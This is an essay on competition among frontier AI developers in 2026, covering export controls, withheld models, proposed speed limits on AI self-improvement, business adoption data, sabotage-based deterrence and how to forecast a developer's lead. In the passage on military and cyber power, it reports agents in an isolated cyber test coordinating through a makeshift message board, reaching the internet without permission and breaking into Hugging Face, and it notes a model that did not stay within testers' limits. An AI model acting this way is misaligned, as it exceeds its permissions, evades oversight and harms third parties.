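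Export controls could therefore matter more after automation than before it. They would work best if governments imposed them early, because a country can keep using the chips it already has, and a software intelligence explosion might end before a shortage of new chips had much effect. Some chips also get past the controls, and ChinaTalk lists smuggled chips among the ways Chinese developers keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to restrict both advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and to add stronger measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists three American bills that Amodei supports for this purpose: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

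In RAND's simulations, strong denial of this kind often failed against self-reinforcing technology, but in those cases the follower was trying to hold back the leader. A leader that denies chips to a follower has an easier task, because it only has to preserve an advantage. Export controls also do not restrain the leader's closest rivals, other American companies with enormous data centres of their own.

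### Models the public cannot test

If the leader stops releasing its best models, rivals lose the chance to copy them and outsiders lose track of who is ahead. Both happened to some extent in 2026.

Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview months before the public could use a comparable model, and let only selected organisations try it. Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an October comment on X in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

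In Epoch AI's public record, OpenAI led for the 180 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. If Mythos was already better than anything OpenAI had in February, OpenAI actually led for at most 79 of those days. A follower that matched Fable 5 would also be about four months further behind than the public record shows. Amodei had an incentive to describe the lead as large, since Anthropic was about to go public. But in a March evaluation, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos, which supports the claim that the model was unusually capable.

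OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra in a different way. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A public test of hacking skill could therefore give Astra a low score on a task that it could do for OpenAI's staff.

Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits testers set. Until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, public rankings probably did not include the company's best model.

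A withheld model can also make a developer look stronger than it is, because a model the developer is afraid to use doesn't help it extend its lead. If GPT-6.1 Astra could not be trusted to stay within its instructions, using it for research inside OpenAI was risky too. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models by 25 September.

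Evidence from inside a company is more useful than any ranking. In November, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, described how METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

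METR's estimate and Epoch's index, which showed no such doubling at the frontier up to September, seem to conflict, but they can both be right if the acceleration is recent or mostly confined to well-specified tasks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated it to "roughly this summer", and models built at the new pace would have reached the public later. I would give METR's estimate more weight than the index as evidence of what was happening inside Anthropic in late 2026. But it covers only one company, so it cannot show whether Anthropic was increasing its lead or its rivals were speeding up too.

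### Several developers accelerating together

Amodei wrote that AI across the industry was starting to help build its successors. If so, several developers might automate their research within months of each other, and no single company would have the technology to itself. But even if rivals stayed a fixed time behind the leader, the capability gap would grow while the acceleration lasted, and Ord warns that this makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

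How far a follower falls behind depends on how the leader's acceleration ends. In the earlier example, the leader's ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, and the follower is four months behind. If the leader's software then stops improving, the follower catches up four months later. If the software instead keeps doubling in quality every two weeks, it doubles eight more times in those four months and is about 250 times as good as the follower's when the follower completes its ninth doubling.

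Nearly simultaneous automation would favour the gradualists if software soon reached a limit, or if followers could still copy much of what the leader found. It would give their view little support if fast progress continued in secret for a year. Even if software soon reached a limit, the leader could do a lot with a four-month lead.

Rivalry among the leading developers might keep their best models on the market. A company that withholds its best model gives up revenue, and a competitor with a similar model can take its customers. If three developers have similar capabilities, one of them will usually want to sell access to its best model, which followers can then distil. But if all three concluded that the best use of their chips was internal research, competition would push them towards secrecy instead.

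### If the leader slows down

The leader might also choose not to use its advantage. Amodei proposed in September that frontier developers improve their models more slowly, without halting training. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks. His plan had three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

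Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though the hotline doesn't limit anyone's progress.

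Anthropic went further in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI improving itself. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to develop later ones. The company had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

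Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. The delay could erase roughly half of a three-month lead Anthropic held over OpenAI or Google, but only an eighth to a quarter of its lead over China. The loss may be smaller, since the company can keep improving the models it already has. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's commercial releases arrived on schedule that autumn.

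The effect of a waiting period is harder to calculate, because a company can continue its research with the previous model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) test the rule using a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the model, Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, delayed it by 126 days. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

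For a competitor, though, 126 days is a long time. It is slightly more than four months, so if only the leader followed the 60-day rule, it could lose an entire lead of the usual size. The 14-day rule would use up about 30% of such a lead. A company might therefore accept two weeks voluntarily but want a law before it waited two months, though these numbers depend on the takeoff model.

Chinese developers would gain less than the full length of any delay by American companies, because they would have less to imitate. According to ChinaTalk, if American companies limited the computing power or automation they used for research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times as much compute, so giving up a large share of their chips would set them back less than it seems. If they instead kept improving their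 models but released them later, the true gap would probably stay the same or widen. ChinaTalk estimates that holding finished models back for six extra months could widen the true gap from six or seven months to about 12 or 13. Holding them back much longer would add little, since Chinese developers would by then be relying on their own work.

That argument is persuasive about followers that depend on imitation, but OpenAI and Google could overtake a cautious Anthropic without copying anything. Only a rule that covered all three companies would remove this danger. It would also make the gradual forecast more accurate, because limiting the rate of progress would stop a constant lag from becoming a growing capability gap. A badly designed rule could instead widen the gap. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use such a rule to slow every company except one it favoured.

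Limiting only the release of new models wouldn't keep rivals' capabilities close to the leader's either. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In that case, followers could no longer distil the best models, while the leader would continue to improve them.

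An agreement to slow research depends on each company believing that the others are complying. Tech Trenches notes that no outsider saw Anthropic's original training date or can confirm the new one. However, the company had also told investors about the delay in a stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check such claims, but thezvi writes that developers have not given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. That intellectual property also keeps rivals from catching up, so a company has to risk some of its lead to prove that it has slowed down.

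## Does a lead in capability become economic or military power?

The best AI model gives its owner no power until someone uses it. A developer can sell it or run businesses with it, and a government can use it for spying or fighting. The gains must also last after competitors catch up. If competitors have an equally good model four months later, the leader keeps only the gains they cannot reverse, such as factories, patents or a disarmed enemy.

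How quickly a lead in capability becomes economic or military power depends heavily on how many people first have to change the way they work. A hospital may need years to reorganise around a new model, but an intelligence agency could immediately use one that finds software flaws.

### How fast businesses adopt AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that before a new AI system affects the economy, companies have to build products around it, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to settle the rules. Because they think using AI widely matters more to a country than inventing it, they wrote in 2025 that America's real advantage over China lay in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise describes the contest between the two countries as a "diffusion marathon" rather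 than a sprint to AGI.

American data fit this view fairly well. The US Census Bureau regularly asks employers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About 18% had in November 2025, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), put the share at 22% by July 2026. At that rate, about two in every hundred firms start using AI during a four-month lead, so a leader could not sign up much of the economy before a follower had an equally good product. Firms that already use AI can switch to a better model much faster, often by changing a software setting, but they can switch away just as easily.

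Adoption has also been predictable. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses extra questions that the Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and January 2026. It reports that firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. Adoption did reach about that level. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans had been similarly accurate in the first half of 2025.

The headline share is the percentage of firms that use AI at all, however little. A shop whose owner writes an advert with AI once a fortnight counts as much as a bank that runs thousands of agents. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the share from 18% to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share was 37% for firms with at least 250 employees. But most firms that use AI use it narrowly.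 According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions.

The wording of the question also makes a large difference. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". From those answers, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated an employment-weighted share of only 11% and concluded that adoption was flattening. The 32% comes from almost the same time, but from a new question about "any business function". The writer Dror Poleg, who charts the series, warns against reading the jump as growth. The flattening is also doubtful, because Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the share rose by 68% on the old question in the year to September 2025.

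Other surveys give much higher numbers because they cover different groups. Allen also cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme and are probably keener on new tools than most. Even so, only about 15% of them had fully integrated AI into their main operations.

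### What the users gain

Many people find AI useful at work without their employers earning more from it. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% thought it had added to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. The 37% was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of large organisations deploying AI agents at scale had risen from 27% to 40%.

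These answers are estimates by employees and executives, not figures from company accounts. The 37% is also a share of organisations, so it would stay the same if AI's contribution at one company grew from 1% of earnings to 4%. But the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and called its effect significant also stayed flat, at about 6%.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports similar results from about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but 89% had seen no effect on productivity from 2023 to 2025. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

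Programming is a good place to find out what happens to the gains, because software passes through stages that researchers can count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. A comparison with non-users from the same week would have been misleading, because many of those were probably using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

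| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. People still have to review the code and decide what to publish, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human effort is only 0.25. If the two start with equal weight at some stage and human effort stays the same, multiplying AI's output by a multiplies the output of that stage by

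(½ × a^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

Tripling AI's output then raises the result by 24%, and unlimited AI output raises it by 26%, so a tenfold and a hundredfold increase have almost the same effect. While people remain the bottleneck, customers therefore have little reason to prefer a developer whose AI writes ten times as much as its rival's, unless the better AI also needs less checking.

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. They can't tell whether the apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them. They also had no data on software that companies write for themselves, which may account for some of the missing gains. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had built something with AI coding tools instead of buying it.

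### Revenue

Customers are nevertheless paying AI developers far more than they did a year ago. Developers usually report annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. OpenAI's finance chief, quoted by Sherwood News, said the company's figure had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. At the end of September, Axios cited anonymous sources who put it at nearly $70 billion, which OpenAI had not confirmed. A rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in less than seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. In August, Reuters reported that Anthropic had passed $65 billion, citing a single unnamed source.

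Even by the lower figure, OpenAI's revenue doubled in about eight months, while the share of American firms using AI rose by only about a fifth over a similar period. Much of the extra money must therefore have come from consumers, foreign customers or firms that already used AI and began to use more of it. This growth gives the developers money for chips. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain, so it can grow quickly while the share of organisations reporting higher earnings stays at 37%. Even if the highest reports are right, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is only about 0.1% of world output.

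### When AI does the whole job

Most of this evidence describes AI that helps people with jobs they already have. An AI that could take over a whole job would require fewer changes from the customer. A company that hires a remote accountant provides an email address, passwords and instructions without redesigning its accounts department. Companies might be able to adopt AI that can do all cognitive work in the same way. Such an AI could review code as well as write it, which would remove the bottleneck in the GitHub data.

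AI as Normal Technology is "extremely skeptical" that agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. Kapoor and Narayanan think developers will have to adapt general abilities to one field at a time, especially where mistakes are expensive. They gave the example in May 2025 that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, which may be weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Their point about mistakes has aged better, because a firm that is liable for its agent's errors will want to test the agent before trusting it with the accounts, however capable it is. Testing could take months, but it would not take the decades that factories needed to reorganise around electricity.

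A developer could also avoid customers' delays by using its best AI in businesses of its own. This would be easiest where a computer can do all the work, as in software or financial trading. It would strengthen the loop between use and improvement that produces a permanent lead in RAND's model. However, the developer would still need customers, and the app marketplaces suggest that making more software doesn't create more demand for it. A drug company run by AI would have to wait for clinical trials, and a manufacturer would have to build factories. In each case, followers would have time to enter the same market with AI only a few months behind the leader's.

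### Military and cyber power

Armed forces depend on factories and training too. If an AI designed a much better drone in a day, its owner would have to build thousands and teach soldiers to use them before gaining much on the battlefield. A rival's AI might produce a comparable design in the meantime.

Cyber operations need far less preparation. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cyber tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. OpenAI hadn't asked them to do this, and no institution had to adopt anything first.

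Breaking into one company falls far short of disarming a country. Chan and colleagues say that a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, but they add that attack and defence there could both move at the speed of AI. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once the defender fixes it, so a four-month lead would be most dangerous if the leader attacked many targets at once, before defenders had an equally good model to search their own systems for flaws.

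Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that even superintelligence would let a country dominate the world. The leader might not get far enough ahead, and a rival that fell behind might steal its model. A nuclear power could probably protect enough of its arsenal to strike back. A country that can still destroy its enemy's cities has a great deal of bargaining power, even if its AI is years out of date. Superintelligence would have to defeat that arsenal to be decisive, and nobody knows whether it could.

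The people who control the leading system might find it easier to gain power inside their own country. Chan and colleagues suggest that a group with secret access could use AI to persuade key decision-makers. Later, once AI ran important state functions, anyone trying to seize power would need the cooperation of fewer officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. This advantage depends on the gap between the group and its own country's institutions, which could be very wide even if two competing developers had equally capable systems.

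Chan and colleagues also give reasons why none of this may happen. AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it surpasses humans in general, which would give governments time to react. The need for experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval could still delay new technology. And if AI helped defenders more than attackers, it could make conflict less likely.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

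A state that expects a rival's lead to become decisive has a reason to attack before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to use that danger to create stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", and they call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

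Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superintelligent scientists could develop new weapons faster than other states could respond, and might even make their nuclear missiles useless. Those states could not rely on its promises of good behaviour, so they would prefer to stop the project. At present they could, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to bury, companies' security is lax and the chip supply chain is fragile. A government that expected this response would have much less reason to start the project. The threatened measures would begin with spying and covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort.

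Under this plan, fully automated AI research is the activity most likely to provoke an attack. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM explains that at that stage a lead of a few months could become a capability gap large enough to threaten a rival. The commenter also counts stealing the leader's model as a kind of sabotage, since theft narrows the gap. A rival might well prefer theft, because it would gain a powerful model and be less likely to start a war.

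### Objections to MAIM

Wildeford and Delaney object that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, because progress comes in small steps and none of them obviously justifies an attack. At Anthropic, for example, Claude leads a growing share of the company's research, but no particular percentage on the way to 100% is a clear point for a foreign government to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no one has yet taken down the American power grid.

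A government also has to know what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although DeepSeek had previewed the model two months earlier. A government might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake a new cloud-computing service for a bid for dominance and attack. The faster a takeoff could be, the more dangerous waiting for better information would seem. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act, and they want inspections to supplement spying. But METR needed Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate how much the company had sped up.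 A foreign intelligence service would have to obtain similar information in secret, and its target might assume the spies had come to steal the model.

Sabotage might not achieve much either. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere. In the United States, a successful attack on the leading company would still leave two others at the frontier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert methods. Deterrence would then depend entirely on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, but China, Russia and the United States, unlike Iran, could answer an attack with a nuclear strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that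 a race would increase existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

The nuclear comparison has a deeper problem, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses as an equation. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike. It will attack only if the value of winning is greater than

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons first. With I = 1, D = 100 and π = 50%, winning has to be worth more than 102. If retaliation would do ten times as much damage, winning has to be worth more than 1,002. The fear of destruction therefore keeps the peace. In this model of an AGI race, a state that waits is no safer, because its rival may cause the same catastrophe. The size of the catastrophe then drops out of the decision, and even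 a terrible risk doesn't discourage racing.

Sabotage could restore the missing deterrent by penalising only the state that races. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that this penalty would be large enough. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Their objection is strong if restraint means abandoning advanced AI altogether, but weaker if the state only has to stop short of fully automated research, because it could then keep data centres and commercial AI services that an attack might destroy.

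Some researchers at RAND want to make a lead less valuable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. If power grids and military networks could withstand attacks by AI several months ahead of the defenders' own, the leader would gain less from striking and its rivals would have less reason to strike first. But thousands of utilities, agencies and companies would have to strengthen their systems, and that would take time, while an attacker could start using a better model at once.

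## How to forecast competition when a break is possible

Forecasters have published many dates for AGI but hardly any estimates of how far ahead its first developer would be. The lead can't be inferred from the date alone, since several companies could reach AGI in the same month or one could reach it two years before the rest. An estimate of the lead has to cover futures with and without AI research speeding itself up, and a median or most likely case can hide how much the lead differs between them.

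### What an AGI date leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

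People often quote such a year without its condition. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50), and the chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

The definition of AGI matters even more for competition. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks. A system this capable would not count if its developer kept it for its own research. The definition also excludes a system that could do all AI research but was mediocre at law. A leader could therefore pull far ahead years before the panel's date for AGI.

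Medians also don't show how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from their own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 describe a typical expert's own uncertainty. If the AGI question follows the same pattern, the equivalent range for the whole panel is about 37 years (26 × √2).

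The panel has underestimated progress in the short term. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of 15 problems. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. These misses are a reason to suspect that the AGI dates are too late, but programming scores are a poor guide to the size of the error.

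On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median date for the first general AI system moved from decades away in 2020 to the early 2030s by 2023. It moved later during 2025 and stood at October 2032 in July 2026. To qualify, a system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics could push the Metaculus date long past the point when AI takes over AI research.

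### Forecasts of the fastest possible progress

The AI Futures Project forecasts the automation of research more directly. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives separate forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. Their first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

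They estimate its date in three ways, by extrapolating METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is the number of times faster that programmers work with AI, and the forecasters give it the most weight. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

time needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That puts the Automated Coder 21 months after August 2026, in about May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the present uplift:

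| Present uplift | Basis | Time to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic employees' own estimates, April 2026 | 13 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | 33 months |
| 1.04 | Bottom of that range | 44 months |

METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees may have given figures that were too high. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all of them, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

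The group now states that its forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government intervention. This makes the technical forecast clearer, but the condition no longer holds, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the autumn of 2026. The condition also doesn't distinguish between the leader slowing down alone and every company slowing down together, which matters a great deal for competition.

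The August update also accounts for the time needed to retrain a model with new methods, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Six months is longer than the usual lag, so by Bostrom's comparison a follower would begin its own takeoff before the leader finished.

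The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario forecast that the best Chinese developer would be about six months behind. The group graded this forecast as basically right because Epoch AI's index shows a gap of about four months. But it also noted that a four-month gap would mean China already had a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which it thought was false. A forecast of the lead can therefore look accurate on public scores and still be wrong about capability.

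### Who leads, and by how much

In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts how concentrated frontier AI would be in 2035. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, according to CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that 46% expected a few actors to be able to develop it and 54% expected dozens, with few answers in between. An average would therefore fall near the middle of the scale and match hardly anybody's forecast.

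Brandt and Segal suggest that one group expects frontier AI to keep requiring so much data and computing power that few can afford it, while the other expects breakthroughs to make it smaller and cheaper. Automated research could complicate both views, because a breakthrough that makes AI cheaper also lets the leader run more automated researchers on its existing chips.

The survey measured the number of developers but not how far ahead any of them was. In its questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the concentrated end of the scale means that two or three actors can build frontier systems. That description would fit both three equally advanced companies and one company two years ahead of two others.

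Forecasts about the United States and China have similar gaps. State of AI considers whether a Chinese developer will take first place on a major leaderboard, which could happen by a fraction of a point or while an American company kept a much better model in-house. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that China has about 15% of the world's AI computing power and that countries other than the United States and China have 10%, and expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Even if they do, the capability gap can widen once AI does the research. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, has published two scenarios for the contest in 2028. Scenarios can show how a lead might grow, but not how likely that is.

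Forecasters could ask about the lead directly. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute have already tried a suitable format in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked for predictions about faster AI progress and its effects on society, conditional on several hypothetical scenarios. A similar survey could ask for three probabilities:

- that AI research will have accelerated itself by 2030;
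- that one developer will lead by more than a year if it has;
- that one developer will lead by more than a year if it hasn't.

Such a survey would need a precise definition of acceleration, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligence explosion is hard to define in measurable terms. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author, includes one candidate, the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. That threshold is met when two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, happen in one year.

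That bar may be too low, because the 2024 speed-up on Epoch AI's index could meet it, even though it came before AI did much of the research. A better bar would require a larger change, such as software quality doubling every two months instead of every 4.5, and evidence that AI's own research caused it.

### A worked example

Suppose that the chance of one developer leading by more than a year in 2030 is 5% if progress stays gradual and 50% if research accelerates itself. These numbers are invented. If p is the chance of acceleration, the overall chance of such a lead is

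0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.50 × p

The table also gives a median lead, based on an assumed typical lead of four months if progress stays gradual and 12 months if research accelerates. In both cases, leads follow a lognormal distribution with the same proportional spread around the typical value.

| Chance of acceleration | Chance of a lead over a year | Chance of no such lead | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
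| 0% | 5% | 95% | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 4.3 months |
| 30% | 18.5% | 81.5% | 5.3 months |

Raising the chance of acceleration from 10% to 30% nearly doubles the risk of a long lead but lengthens the median lead by only a month. In all three cases, the most likely outcome is that no developer is more than a year ahead, so a forecaster who publishes only the most likely outcome would make the same forecast each time.

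The median barely changes because gradual progress is still more likely, and most leads under gradual progress are short. Long leads are ten times as likely with acceleration as without it, so the risk changes a lot. Acceleration accounts for 53% of the risk even when it has only a 10% chance, and for 81% when it has a 30% chance.

People can also reach the same total for different reasons. Someone who gives acceleration a 30% chance, but thinks followers would copy well enough to cut the 50% to 20%, also arrives at 9.5%. Evidence about copying should move that person's forecast a lot, while the person who started from 10% and 50% should care more about whether research is accelerating.

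The argument that economic feedback can make a lead permanent affects the 5% chance of a long lead without acceleration. If customers and investors raised that chance to 15%, the total chance of a long lead would be 18.5%, even with only a 10% chance of acceleration. A forecast for 2030 would still miss part of the argument, because a six-month lead that no rival can close may matter more than a 14-month lead that disappears by 2032.

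The outcome in 2030 won't settle which forecast was right. If nobody leads by more than a year, both the person who said 18.5% and the person who said 5% will have seen the result they thought most likely. Forecasters therefore need earlier evidence.

### Evidence that would change the odds

Several measurements could help, though outsiders can make few of them well:

| Indicator | Favours gradual competition | Counts against it | Who has the data |
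|---|---|---|---|
| Lag in doublings of software quality | Stays near 0.9 or falls | Rises to 2 or more | The public has scores; companies have the best data on doubling times |
| Time between internal use and release | Stays short at every company | Grows, mainly at the leader | Companies and their evaluators |
| r with computing power held fixed | Clearly below 1 | Clearly above 1 | Companies |
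| Generation time | Stays at three months or more | Falls to weeks | Companies |
| Leader's share of customers and chips | Steady or falling | Keeps rising | Companies, investors and chip suppliers |

The first four mainly help decide whether general intelligence or automated research would break the trend. The last mainly concerns a permanent lead without a break.

Software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, so a four-month lag is about 0.9 doublings. If quality doubled every two months, the same lag would be two doublings. Measuring the lag in doublings would therefore show a growing gap even if the lag in months stayed the same.

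Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. One of them, the yearly percentage reduction in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, would help here. But companies should report the doubling time of efficiency instead, because percentages can make very different rates of progress look similar. Doubling every 4.5 months reduces the computing power needed by 84% a year, a sixfold improvement, while doubling every two months reduces it by 98%, a 64-fold improvement.

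The metric has other weaknesses. It can improve while the best achievable score stays the same, because it measures only how much computing power a system needs to reach an old level of performance. Some of the gains also come from larger training runs. In one comparison, the transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computing power. Accurate estimates may require companies to train extra models they will never sell.

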